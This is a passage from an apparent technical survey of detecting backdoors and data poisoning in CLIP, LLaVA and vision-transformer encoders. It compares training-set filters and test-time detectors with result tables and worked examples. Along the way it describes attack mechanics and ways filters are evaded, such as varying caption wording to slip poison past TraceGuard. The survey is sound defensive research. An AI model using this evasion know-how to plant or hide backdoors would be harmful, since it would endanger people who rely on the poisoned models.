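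Each image gets the score g = ½ŝ + ½f, where ŝ is the percentile rank of the image's spectral score within its class, and f is 1 if k-means puts the image in the smaller group and 0 otherwise. If the smaller group makes up more than 35% of the class, aegis-scan treats the split as natural and sets f to 0 for the whole class. The results are averages over five training runs.

| Images | Poisoned share of dataset | Spectral AUC | Clustering true positive rate | Combined AUC |
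|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs | 1% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| Chest radiographs | 5% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| Chest radiographs | 10% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.545 | 0.0% | 0.545 |

On the radiographs, the combination beats spectral signatures, but clustering nearly solves the problem by itself, and Tamang doesn't claim that the combination improves on clustering. In one run, clustering flagged all 235 poisoned radiographs and no clean ones. Flagging only the images that both methods found suspicious caught 145 of the poisoned radiographs.

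In the last row, both methods fail while the backdoor works on 97.2% of triggered images. Each CIFAR-10 class is a tenth of the dataset, so relabelling another tenth of the dataset as the target class leaves that class half poisoned. Tamang suggests that the smaller group then exceeded the 35% limit, which would explain why clustering flagged nothing in any class.

Tamang does not have an explanation for why spectral signatures failed, but the scoring formula may explain it. If half of the points in the two-feature example are at (4, 0), the mean moves to (2, 0), midway between the groups. Each poisoned image then scores 4 and clean images score 5 on average, because the squared distance doesn't show which side of the mean a point is on. This is also why the proof by Tran and colleagues requires a poisoned share below one half. The earlier CIFAR-10 rows fit this explanation, since the spectral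 AUC falls as the poisoned share of the target class rises from 9% to 33%.

With no poison in CIFAR-10, clustering falsely flagged about 3% of the images in two of the five runs and none in the other three. All of these tests used a visible square and wrong labels, the kind of attack the two methods were designed to catch.

### CLIP has captions instead of classes

Both methods begin by sorting images by label, but CLIP's images have captions instead of labels. The poison can also be rare, since an attacker can get an almost perfect success rate by altering 0.01% of the image-caption pairs.

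*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) first tests two existing detectors that can run without classes. Anti-Backdoor Learning flags images whose loss is unusually low, on the theory that networks fit poisoned images easily. But in CLIP an image's loss depends on which other image-caption pairs are in its batch, and the method's AUC for a patch trigger was 0.28, worse than guessing. Cognitive Distillation searches for the smallest part of an image that preserves the network's output. Its AUC was 0.97 for the patch but 0.49 for the clean-label version, in which the captions already named the target.

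Ordinary outlier detection, which is much older than backdoor research, worked better. The trainer trains CLIP on the suspect data, then takes random batches of 2,048 image-text pairs and measures how closely other embeddings surround each image's embedding. Poisoned images share a strong feature, the trigger, so their embeddings form a tight clump far from everything else. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, however, a batch contains only 0.2 poisoned images on average. A poisoned image therefore rarely shares a batch with others from its clump, and its nearest neighbours are usually clean and distant.

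To measure this, let k-dist(q) be the distance from embedding q to its kth nearest neighbour among the image and caption embeddings in the batch. Huang and colleagues use k = 16. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) compares this distance with the same distance for each neighbour:

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σₒ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o)

where o runs over the k nearest neighbours of q. A clean image whose surroundings are as crowded as its neighbours' scores about 1. If a poisoned image has a k-dist of 0.9 and its neighbours all have 0.3, it scores 3. A variant called DAO raises each ratio to a power that depends on how many dimensions the data locally occupies, and gives similar results.

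Huang and colleagues trained CLIP on 2.3 million pairs from CC3M, a public collection of captioned web images, with "banana" as the attacker's target. The last column gives the share of clean images that SLOF flags when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the poisoned ones.

| Image encoder | Trigger | Poisoned share | Attack success rate | SLOF AUC | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
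| ResNet-50 | Patch | 0.01% | 100.0% | 0.999 | 0.25% |
| ResNet-50 | Blended | 0.1% | 75.9% | 0.999 | 0.03% |
| ResNet-50 | Patch, correct captions | 0.07% | 95.0% | 0.971 | 11.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Patch | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.964 | 22.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | Blended | 0.1% | 95.8% | 0.884 | 62.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Patch, correct captions | 0.07% | 19.0% | 0.715 | 79.1% |

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. Detection performance differs more between them than the AUCs show. With the transformer, plain k-dist does better than SLOF on the first two triggers, flagging 6.2% and 0.07% of clean images, but neither method works when the captions are correct. A trainer who wants a transformer can avoid this problem by training a ResNet-50 first, using it to clean the data, and training the transformer on what remains.

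Even in the first row, catching about 220 poisoned images means flagging about 5,700 clean ones. Removing that many clean images does little harm to a training set. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained the ResNet-50 model. The success rate of the patch attack dropped from 100% to 0%, and accuracy on clean images from 17.0% to 16.2%. Both accuracies are low because 2.3 million pairs is very little data for CLIP. The worst result was for a dataset with three triggers and three targets, where the attack still worked 15% of the time.

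The method depends on poisoned images being rare. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a batch contains about 205 poisoned images, so all 16 nearest neighbours of a poisoned image can be poisoned too, and the AUC of SLOF drops to 0.63. Raising the number of neighbours, k, from 16 to 256 restores the AUC to almost 1. Huang and colleagues consider such rates unrealistic for web data, citing an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of a large dataset costs about $10 and poisoning 0.1% about $10,000.

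Scoring all of CC3M took 15 minutes on four data-centre GPUs, but training the model that supplies the embeddings took about 100 GPU-hours.

### 798 birthday cakes

Huang and colleagues also ran the detector on CC3M without adding any poison and looked at the images with the highest scores. Some were placeholders reading "this image is no longer available". Others were similar pictures that all had the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". There were 798 of these, or about 0.03% of the pairs, three times the share a patch attack needs.

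Huang and colleagues tested whether CLIP had learned a shortcut from the cake images. Starting from one of those images, they used gradients to search for a pattern that would pull any picture's embedding towards the cake caption while covering as little of the picture as possible. When they added the pattern to photographs of other things, their own CC3M model chose the cake caption 92.4% of the time. A ResNet-50 model released by OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, did so 98.9% of the time.

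OpenCLIP trained that model on CC12M, a larger collection than CC3M, where the 798 images were found. The released model may have learned from the same cake images or similar ones, but the experiment doesn't show that those 798 images caused its behaviour.

By the usual definition, this is a spurious correlation rather than a backdoor, because nobody planned it. But the model's owner faces much the same risk, since anyone who discovers the pattern can use it. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) uses the word "backdoor" for patterns of this kind in models that no one has attacked.

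A more serious doubt is that the cakes may not have caused the effect, and the search may simply have found an adversarial example. Huang and colleagues checked this by repeating the search for "a photo of great white shark", and the two resulting patterns worked 45.4% and 13.1% of the time. That supports their interpretation, but those searches started from random noise, while the cake search started from a picture of the target. Pasting the original cake pictures onto other photographs would be a more direct test.

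If the cakes are the cause, the detector could find them because they were in the training data. Searching the training data cannot reveal a pattern that exists only in the finished model. When *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* mixed images carrying such patterns with clean ones, activation clustering could not distinguish the mixed sets from purely clean sets.

A trainer cleaning a dataset can remove the cakes without settling any of this, but someone investigating a suspected attack would have to settle it.

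### Filtering before training

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, avoid training a model on the suspect data at all. They argue that an attacker can make each poisoned pair look plausible, but that the poisoned pairs together must still push the model towards the same behaviour, or the attack fails. Their filter therefore looks for relationships between pairs. It uses embeddings from OpenAI's public CLIP model, which never trained on the poisoned data, and takes six measurements for each pair:

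- how similar its caption is to the captions of the 10 most similar images;
- how similar its image is to the images with the 10 most similar captions;
- how much its set of related pairs changes if one looks for similar images first and similar captions second, or the other way round;
- how much closer it is to its neighbours in one medium than in the other;
- how often its most common phrase occurs in the dataset;
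- how much better its caption would match those of similar images if one phrase were deleted.

A stop sign captioned "speed limit" would do badly on the first of these, because the most similar images have captions about stop signs.

TraceGuard turns the measurements into five rankings and counts how many of them place a pair in the top 10%. Pairs with high counts form a suspicious set, and TraceGuard sets its size by how sharply the counts inside it differ from the rest. It may then revise the set, for example by selecting every pair that contains a phrase that is rare overall but common in the suspicious set. Unlike the method of Tran and colleagues, TraceGuard doesn't require the trainer to guess how much of the data is poisoned.

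Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. Thirteen of the 19 attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time against models trained on the remaining data.

Li and colleagues also tested Huang and colleagues' detector, which removed only 7.4% of the poison on average. On a patch attack, it removed 4.8% of the poisoned pairs and 5.0% of the clean ones, no better than chance, although Huang and colleagues had reported an AUC of 0.999 for the same kind of attack. Li and colleagues don't specify which encoder they used. An encoder that has never trained on the poisoned data shouldn't respond strongly to the trigger, and without that response the poisoned images wouldn't form a distant clump. If they used such an encoder, the test is weak evidence of how well the detector works when used as its designers intended.

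The ToxicTextCLIP attack still succeeded 94.0% of the time after TraceGuard had removed 91% of the attack's poisoned pairs. In a follow-up experiment, removing every poisoned pair lowered the success rate to 1.6%, so the few pairs that TraceGuard missed were enough to sustain the backdoor.

Results also changed a lot with the encoder and the dataset. Against the BadCLIP++ attack, the filter removed all of the poisoned images using embeddings from one version of CLIP but 1% using another. In the main comparison, it caught every BadCLIP++ image at a poisoning rate that works out to about 0.3%. But when Li and colleagues rebuilt the dataset to vary the rate, it caught none at any of the four rates they tried below 5%.

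An attacker who knows about the filter can sometimes evade it by varying the wording of the captions. This didn't help with BadCLIP++, but for an attack that uses a trigger word, two alternative phrasings cut the share of poison the filter removed from 100% to 12.7% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%.

The filter doesn't reliably identify a clean dataset either. On unpoisoned data, TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of each single-source collection and 20% of a mixture of several sources. In the mixture, it removed 41% of the examples from CC3M but only 6% of those from another source.

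## Judging a single incoming image by its embedding

A trainer can compare thousands of training images with one another, but someone who downloads a finished encoder or pays for an embedding service has no training set and must judge each image as it arrives. Suppose this user sees only the encoder's final vector. For a photograph of a stop sign with a Post-it, that vector may look ordinary, which is what attacks like BadEncoder are designed to achieve. The user therefore has to compare the vector with altered copies of the image, the image itself, or sentences that describe it.

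### Detectors that read only the answer

The first detectors to use altered copies of the image relied on the model's predicted class instead of its embedding. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends the incoming image with randomly chosen clean pictures and records the model's prediction for each blend. Blending a clean stop sign with a dog, a boat and a lorry should produce varied predictions, but if the sign has a Post-it that acts as a trigger, the model may predict "speed limit" every time. STRIP measures this variety as entropy, which is zero when the model is always certain of the same class, and flags images with low entropy. In tests on handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs, a threshold that rejected 1% of clean images let through less than 1% of triggered ones overall.

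*DetectViT*, by Huang and colleagues, describes three later detectors that alter the image in other ways. SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values by several factors and checks whether the label changes. TeCo degrades the image, for example by blurring it, and measures how consistent the label remains. PatchProcessing manipulates patches of the image and checks whether the label flips. STRIP needs class scores and some clean pictures to blend in, while the other three use the predicted labels.

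All four depend on detecting whether the answer has changed, which is easy when the answer is one of ten classes. It is harder in image search or LLaVA captioning, where there are no class labels. An embedding changes a little whenever the image does, and a chat model can describe the same picture in many different words.

CLIP does produce labels if the user supplies a list of class names. *BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) used this to test three of the detectors on backdoored CLIP models. With "ant" as the attacker's target, TeCo had an AUC of 0.934 for a patch trigger and 0.974 for a blended one, while STRIP had 0.597 and 0.215. The 0.215 means that STRIP usually ranked triggered images as less suspicious than clean ones, perhaps because blending in another picture weakens a faint overlay until the backdoor stops working.

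TeCo took more than ten hours to check 50,000 images. It also failed on a harder attack, Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP, with an AUC of 0.443.

### BackdoorIDS: covering the picture patch by patch

*BackdoorIDS*, which Huang and colleagues released in March 2026, masks more and more of an image and measures how far the embedding moves. They found that an active trigger draws almost all of the encoder's attention, so masking the rest of the image barely moves the embedding. Once the mask hides enough of the trigger, attention returns to the rest of the image and the embedding jumps. A clean image has no trigger, so its embedding usually drifts gradually.

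The method has six steps:

1. Divide the image into a grid of 16 × 16 patches. In a 224 × 224 image, each patch is 14 pixels wide.
2. Mask the 256 patches one after another in random order, saving a copy each time, and stop three quarters of the way through. Beyond that point, even a clean image has lost so much that its embedding shifts abruptly.
3. Run the encoder on every copy to get a sequence of embeddings.
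4. Calculate the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the first five embeddings.
5. Multiply this average by a scaling factor s to get a clustering radius.
6. Cluster the whole sequence using that radius, and flag the image if there is more than one cluster.

A Post-it that covers four patches has about a 95% chance of losing at least two of them before the masking stops.

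The clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, doesn't require the number of clusters in advance. With the settings used here, it first finds embeddings that have at least five embeddings, including themselves, within the radius. It then links those that lie within the radius of each other. A trail of embeddings can therefore form one cluster even if its ends are far apart, as long as it has no large gap.

Take two invented images, with s = 5. In the clean one, copies one step apart in the sequence have a cosine distance of 0.002, copies two steps apart 0.004, and so on. The first five copies make ten pairs, with an average distance of

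(4 × 0.002 + 3 × 0.004 + 2 × 0.006 + 1 × 0.008) / 10 = 0.004

The radius is 5 × 0.004 = 0.02. Every copy has many neighbours within that distance, so the copies form an unbroken chain and there is one cluster.

In the triggered image, each step moves the embedding by only 0.0005 while the Post-it still triggers the backdoor. The average is 0.001, and DBSCAN's radius is 0.005. After 110 patches, the mask has covered half of the Post-it and the embedding jumps by 0.3. Each later step moves it by 0.002, as in the clean image. No copy from before the jump lies within 0.005 of a copy from after it, so DBSCAN finds two clusters and the method flags the image.

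The narrow radius helps as much as the jump does. A jump of 0.01 would split the triggered image's trail but not the clean image's.

Each image serves as its own comparison, but the method needs a suitable value of s. Huang and colleagues used 5 for small networks and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA, so a customer who doesn't know what kind of encoder a service runs would have to guess. They found that a large value is safer, because raising s reduces false positives quickly but true positives slowly.

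### What BackdoorIDS catches, and what it costs

Huang and colleagues put triggers on 5% of the test images. DRUPE, one of the attacks they tested, resembles BadEncoder but also trains the encoder to distribute the embeddings of triggered images like those of clean ones. BadVision puts a backdoor in LLaVA's encoder, so that a faint overlay makes the model describe an aeroplane. BadCLIP is again the attack by Liang and colleagues.

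| Attack | Encoder | True positive rate | False positive rate | Clean accuracy without detector | Clean accuracy with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 95.78% | 17.38% | 79.11% | 65.69% |
| DRUPE | ResNet-34 | 82.75% | 19.18% | 74.99% | 55.95% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.08% | 28.38% | 57.48% | 42.49% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 95.84% | 25.76% | 61.39% | 46.92% |
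| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5 | 97.00% | 23.78% | 85.30 (caption score) | 68.68 (caption score) |

The last column counts every rejected image as a wrong answer. On BadCLIP with the vision transformer, rejecting flagged images lowered the attack success rate from 99.99% to 4.12%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 61.39% to 46.92%. The detector wrongly flagged about 12,200 of the 47,500 clean images in that test, and false alarms would make up a larger share of the flagged images if fewer than 5% of the images contained triggers.

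The user could try to clean suspicious images instead of rejecting them. SampDetox, for example, adds noise to an image and then uses an image generator to remove the noise, hopefully along with the trigger. On the same attack it left clean accuracy at 49.34%, hardly better than BackdoorIDS, and the backdoor still worked 46.57% of the time.

BackdoorIDS's low detection rate for DRUPE is less serious than it looks, because only 49% of the triggered images it missed activated the backdoor, compared with 90% of those it caught.

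The false alarms are harder to excuse. One likely cause is that the parts removed from the first five copies are sometimes only plain sky or wall. The embedding then hardly moves, so the radius is set very small and an ordinary change later in the sequence breaks the trail. This would explain why false positives fell sharply when Huang and colleagues used more than five copies to set the radius. A coarser grid of 8 × 8 patches also helped. On BadCLIP with the transformer, it cut false positives from 25.76% to 6.67%, though true positives also fell, from 95.84% to 86.4%. For many users, that would be a better trade-off than the default.

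Some clean photographs may also behave like triggered ones. If the only notable object in a picture is a small, distant stop sign, covering it could change the embedding sharply, just as covering a trigger does.

The order of masking matters little overall. Across ten random orders, both rates varied by less than two percentage points.

### DeDe: rebuilding the picture from its embedding

*DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) compares the embedding with the image it came from. It trains a network called a decoder to rebuild an image from its embedding. An embedding doesn't preserve enough detail for this, so the decoder also receives a few patches of the original image, which supply colours and textures.

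If a stop sign with a Post-it on it has the embedding of a speed-limit sign, the decoder might draw a speed-limit sign in a stop sign's colours, or produce nonsense. Either way, the decoder's output should differ from the original image more than usual.

During training, the decoder receives a random 10% of each image and learns to minimize the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. When checking a new image, it receives only 1%, so it has to rely more on the embedding. DeDe flags the image if the squared difference is more than 1.5 times the average during training.

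The decoder learns from auxiliary images, which don't need labels. Hou and colleagues allow up to 1% of them to be poisoned. In one version of their tests, the auxiliary images came from the dataset the attacker had used to plant the backdoor. In another, they came from STL-10, an unrelated collection of photographs of animals and vehicles. When Huang and colleagues later compared DeDe with BackdoorIDS, they used STL-10 and got much worse results. Each cell below gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

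| Attack | Hou and colleagues, attacker's dataset | Hou and colleagues, STL-10 | Huang and colleagues, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 93.1%, 6.9% | 97.2%, 2.8% | 89.0%, 18.5% |
| DRUPE | 97.6%, 2.4% | 92.1%, 7.9% | 69.9%, 20.9% |
| BadCLIP, vision transformer | 85.0%, 14.9% | 72.1%, 27.9% | 55.1%, 28.0% |
| BadVision | not tested | not tested | 7.0%, 29.7% |

On BadVision, DeDe flagged clean images four times as often as triggered ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the images, which makes reconstruction more prone to error. They also say that, in general, DeDe's success depends heavily on how closely the auxiliary data resemble the encoder's training data. The two problems may be connected, because the decoder learns to turn embeddings into pictures only from the images it trains on. If those images show only animals and vehicles, the decoder may reconstruct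 a cluttered kitchen badly whether or not the photograph has a trigger, and the size of the error is then a poor sign of a backdoor.

The auxiliary data may be only part of the explanation. The two groups also tested different images. For BadEncoder and DRUPE, Huang and colleagues used house numbers and traffic signs, which look very different from the images in STL-10. But Hou and colleagues report that DeDe also worked on traffic signs, where filtering with it reduced DRUPE's attack success rate from 99.5% to 0.9%.

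The choice of threshold probably matters too. In nearly all of Hou and colleagues' main results, the share of triggered images missed equals the share of clean images flagged (for BadEncoder, for instance, both are 6.9%). This suggests they picked the threshold after seeing which images were triggered, which a real user can't do. Setting the threshold by the rule of 1.5 times the training error might make the two rates less equal.

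They also adjusted DeDe for one attack, CTRL, which hides its trigger in the image's frequencies and gives triggered images embeddings far from any clean ones. The decoder would never have trained on embeddings from that region, so they filled it with the embeddings of random noise and gave the decoder more of each picture. With these changes, the AUC was 0.912, but a user who doesn't know which attack to expect wouldn't know to make them.

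### Comparing the image with sentences

A user who can also get embeddings of text, from an encoder trained together with the image encoder, doesn't need to alter the picture or train anything. Niu and colleagues' own detector, BDetCLIP, relies on how an image responds to good and bad descriptions. For every class on the user's list, a language model writes several accurate descriptions, mentioning for example the shape and colour of a stop sign. It also writes one irrelevant sentence, such as "The bright sun cast shadows on the bustling city street", which BDetCLIP adds to the class name. The score for an image x is

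Ω(x) = Σ_c [ cos(x, descriptions of c) − cos(x, name of c plus irrelevant sentence) ]

where c runs over the classes, cos is the cosine similarity of the embeddings, and the first term uses the average embedding of the descriptions. Niu and colleagues found that clean images react strongly to the difference between the two kinds of text. Triggered images react less, possibly because their embeddings contain less of the meaning that a description could match. BDetCLIP flags images with a low score.

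Against four simple attacks, the average AUC was between 0.946 and 0.975, depending on the target class. Checking 50,000 images took about three minutes. But detection is sensitive to small choices in the wording. Raising the maximum length of the irrelevant sentence from 10 to 30 words reduced the AUC for a blended trigger from 0.887 to 0.644. BadCLIP was again much harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.694, below STRIP's 0.794 on the same attack.

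*Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an image matches only one caption or also its paraphrases. A photograph of a real speed-limit sign has an embedding close to "a photo of a speed limit sign" and to other captions with the same meaning, which the paper calls deep matching. Suppose an attacker uses a backdoor to make a stop sign with a trigger on it match that caption. The backdoor ties the trigger to the caption without teaching the encoder to associate the stop sign with speed limits in general. The triggered image's embedding is therefore close to the caption but further from its paraphrases, which the paper calls shallow matching.

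To use invented numbers, a real speed-limit sign might be at a distance of 1.20 from the caption and 1.22 on average from the paraphrases, while a stop sign with a Post-it is at 1.15 and 1.35. The triggered image is closer to the caption than the real sign is, so it can be detected only by its greater distance from the paraphrases.

Any single paraphrase may be a poor test, so their method, Subspace Detection, builds a whole region of them. PaperNotes, a website that summarises research papers, sets out the steps under the paper's own title:

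1. CLIP predicts a caption for the image.
2. The defender collects variants of the caption by paraphrasing it, translating it and changing its font.
3. Principal component analysis finds a low-dimensional space that approximately contains the embeddings of the caption and its variants.
4. Within that space, the defender samples new points by starting at the original caption and moving past the variants, discarding points that stray too far in meaning.
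5. A bell-shaped distribution fitted to these points describes the region. The defender repeats the sampling and fitting, three times by default, and combines the results.
6. The suspicion score is the average distance from the image's embedding to points drawn from the region.

A small set of clean images from the user's own task determines the threshold. Sampling away from the original caption in step 4 is essential because it moves the region farther from triggered images. Sampling in the opposite direction lowered the AUC for a patch trigger from 0.962 to 0.525.

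According to PaperNotes, the detector's average AUC over seven attacks on a ResNet-50 version of CLIP was 0.922, compared with 0.686 for a single paraphrase and 0.456 for STRIP. On sketches, the detector's AUC was 0.873. These attacks taught the model to match a target caption, and an attacker might weaken the detector by also training on paraphrases of that caption.

### What an embedding service would allow

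An embedding service accepts half-masked photographs like any other images, so whether a customer can use these methods depends mainly on rate limits and price. At Jina AI's limit of 100 requests a minute, a website with 10,000 uploads a day would need 13 days to check one day's images with BackdoorIDS if it sent the masked copies one at a time. The 8 × 8 grid needs only about 48 copies per image, but that would still take more than three days, so the service would be practical for little more than spot checks of suspicious images. When run on a local graphics card, BackdoorIDS took 0.2 seconds per image with CLIP's transformer.

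DeDe needs most of its time and requests at the start, before it judges any images. In one test, Hou and colleagues trained the decoder on 50,000 images in about 70 minutes. Training doesn't change the encoder or require its gradients, so a customer could in principle train the decoder on embeddings collected from a service. Collecting 50,000 embeddings would take a little over eight hours at the same rate limit. After that, each new image needs one request.

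| Method | What the defender must be able to read | Encoder runs per image | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorIDS | Image embeddings | About 190, or 48 with the coarse grid | A scaling factor that suits the encoder |
| DeDe | Image embeddings | 1 | Auxiliary images and a decoder trained on them |
| BDetCLIP | Image and text embeddings in one space | 1 | A list of classes, descriptions of each, and a threshold |
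| Subspace Detection | Image and text embeddings in one space | 1 | Candidate captions, variants of them, and a small clean reference set |

BDetCLIP and Subspace Detection can reuse the same text embeddings for many images, which makes them the cheapest to run through a service. They don't work with image-only encoders, such as the one in the original BadEncoder attack on small photographs. BackdoorIDS and DeDe work with both image-only and image-text encoders. However, in a later test by Huang and colleagues, BackdoorIDS detected only 5% of triggered images when the backdoor was in the classification head.

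## Judging a single incoming image by attention and other internal signals

A defender with access to a vision encoder's parameters can read its intermediate computations, including the attention weights, as well as the final embedding. Checking attention could be faster, because a single run of the encoder produces every attention weight, while BackdoorIDS needs about 190 runs. It could also catch attacks that embedding checks miss, since an attacker who has made a triggered image's embedding look ordinary may not have done the same for its attention weights.

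### Attention heads that agree too much

Huang and colleagues aimed for both gains with DetectViT in November 2026. DetectViT uses only the row of each attention table that holds the class token's weights for the patches. In ViT-Base, this is 144 × 196 = 28,224 numbers per image, about 0.5% of the full tables.

On a clean photograph, the attention heads reportedly look at different parts of the picture and concentrate their attention to about the same degree. A patch trigger pulls nearly all of them to the same spot. With a faint overlay, some heads spread their attention over almost every image patch, while others focus on the few where the overlay is strongest. An earlier detector, BYE, flags only unusually concentrated attention, so it misses overlays. *TCAP* (2026), which deals with chat models that accept images, explains that a model has to gather a whole-image pattern from the whole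 image, so its attention stays about as spread out as usual.

DetectViT therefore computes two scores. Within one layer, let aₕ be head h's weights over the patches, rescaled to add up to 1. The consistency c is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of heads:

c = average of cos(aₕ, aₖ) over all pairs h, k

The other score starts from each head's entropy, which is low when the head concentrates on a few patches and high when it spreads out. It measures how much the entropies differ between the H heads:

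Eₕ = −Σᵢ aₕᵢ log aₕᵢ

v = (1/H) Σₕ (Eₕ − Ē)²

where i runs over the patches and Ē is the average entropy. DetectViT calculates c and v in every layer and keeps the largest value of each.

To set the thresholds, the defender runs 64 or 128 clean images from any collection through the encoder and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each score. DetectViT flags a new image if either of its scores exceeds μ + 3σ.

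### Three heads and four patches

This invented example uses a layer with three attention heads and an image cut into four patches. The numbers under each head are its weights for the four patches, in order.

| Image | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Consistency c | Entropy variance v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Post-it in patch 4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 1.00 | 0 |
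| Faint overlay | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

For the clean image, the dot product of any two heads is 0.07 + 0.07 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.16. Each head's squared length is 0.52, so the cosine similarity is 0.16/0.52 ≈ 0.31. All three heads have the same entropy, so its variance is zero. The Post-it raises the consistency to 1 but leaves the variance at zero.

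With the overlay, the entropies are 1.39, 0.17 and 0.17 (mean 0.57, variance 0.33). The consistency score is almost the same as for the clean image, so a defender who used only that score would not detect the overlay.

In practice, attention heads also agree closely on clean images. In three of Huang and colleagues' tests, average consistency in the layer where agreement peaks was 0.84, 0.88 and 0.93 for clean images, and 1.00, 1.00 and 0.98 for triggered ones. The method works more because agreement varies so little from one clean image to the next than because the heads look at different places on clean images.

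### DetectViT against five other detectors

Huang and colleagues tested four attacks, with triggers on 5% of the images. BadViT uses a small patch in the top left corner, and BadCLIP uses a larger one in the centre. BadVision puts a faint overlay on images that LLaVA then captions. TrojViT places several small patches in positions chosen separately for each image. Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

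| Detector | BadViT | TrojViT | BadCLIP | BadVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCo | 78.0%, 61.9% | 55.0%, 51.8% | 99.2%, 39.5% | not applicable |
| SCALE-UP | 88.7%, 30.7% | 85.0%, 42.0% | 91.8%, 65.0% | not applicable |
| PatchProcessing | 90.6%, 18.4% | 87.6%, 21.4% | 87.0%, 26.8% | not applicable |
| DeDe | 64.0%, 23.3% | 50.2%, 25.8% | 55.1%, 28.0% | 7.0%, 29.7% |
| BackdoorIDS | 80.8%, 9.7% | 5.0%, 10.8% | 93.2%, 16.9% | 96.0%, 16.0% |
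| DetectViT | 100%, 1.6% | 90.8%, 5.9% | 100%, 0.2% | 96.0%, 3.0% |

The largest improvement is in false alarms. BackdoorIDS catches as many BadVision images as DetectViT but wrongly flags five times as many clean ones. (Its rates here also differ from those that Huang and colleagues had published in March, when it flagged 25.8% of the clean images in the BadCLIP test. They don't explain the change.)

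DetectViT needs both scores, because consistency alone caught none of the BadVision images and entropy variance alone caught only 44.2% of the TrojViT images. A trigger's appearance doesn't reliably predict which score will detect it. DRUPE, the attack that makes triggered embeddings resemble clean ones, uses a patch, yet entropy variance accounted for almost all detections of its images.

DetectViT had an AUC of at least 0.97 on five further attacks, including DRUPE. On another, which hides its trigger in the low frequencies of the image, DetectViT caught 93.4% of the triggered images, while DeDe and BackdoorIDS caught none. SCALE-UP, which uses only labels, caught all of them but wrongly flagged 11.3% of the clean images, compared with 7.1% for DetectViT.

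DetectViT took between 0.012 and 0.023 seconds per image. Nearly all of that time went to running the encoder, which the model's owner has to do anyway. DetectViT needs a class token, which some vision transformers lack.

### An odd input or a backdoor?

Huang and colleagues' version of TrojViT puts the whole backdoor in the classification head and leaves the encoder's behaviour unchanged. BackdoorIDS and DetectViT both use only the encoder. BackdoorIDS flags clean images about twice as often as triggered ones, but DetectViT catches 90.8% of the triggered images. These results don't explain how DetectViT can detect a backdoor that lies outside the encoder.

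It doesn't. It finds the trigger. Zheng, Lou and Jiang (2022), in *TrojViT*, describe an attacker who first designs a trigger that attracts the attention of a clean model and only afterwards changes some weights. In one test on a small vision transformer, the trigger alone made the untouched model give the attacker's answer 31.2% of the time. Changing 213 of the model's 22 million weights raised that to 99.96%. (Those weights were in the last attention layer as well as the classifier, so the original attack isn't quite the one that Huang and colleagues tested.)

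If the attack leaves the encoder unchanged, the attention weights are unchanged too, so DetectViT would flag the same picture in a model with no backdoor. Huang and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that their scores generalise to any trigger that influences attention, "like adversarial examples". *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) describes adversarial patches for ordinary vision transformers that can direct every token's attention to a single token, and finds that a patch covering 0.5% of the picture can reduce a model's accuracy to zero.

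A website that screens uploads may not need to distinguish the two kinds of picture, since it would reject both. But the difference matters to someone who has to decide whether a supplier planted a backdoor, and a flag from DetectViT isn't enough to decide that.

The opposite error is also possible, since an attacker could put a backdoor outside the encoder and choose a trigger that doesn't attract unusual attention. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) studies backdoors in the trained prompts that some developers add to CLIP. These backdoors leave both encoders unchanged, and the image embeddings of clean and triggered pictures largely overlap. Huang and colleagues didn't test DetectViT on this kind of attack, and its results on TrojViT, whose trigger is designed to attract attention, are a poor guide to how it would perform.

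TrojViT is also easier for other methods to detect than BackdoorIDS's 5% suggests. PatchProcessing catches 87.6% of the triggered images from labels alone, because the label comes after the classification head. The triggered embeddings probably carry some trace of the trigger too, since DeDe's AUC on them was 0.72, although Huang and colleagues say they are indistinguishable from clean ones. Using the attention weights here mostly lowers the false positive rate.

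### Why clean images set off the alarm

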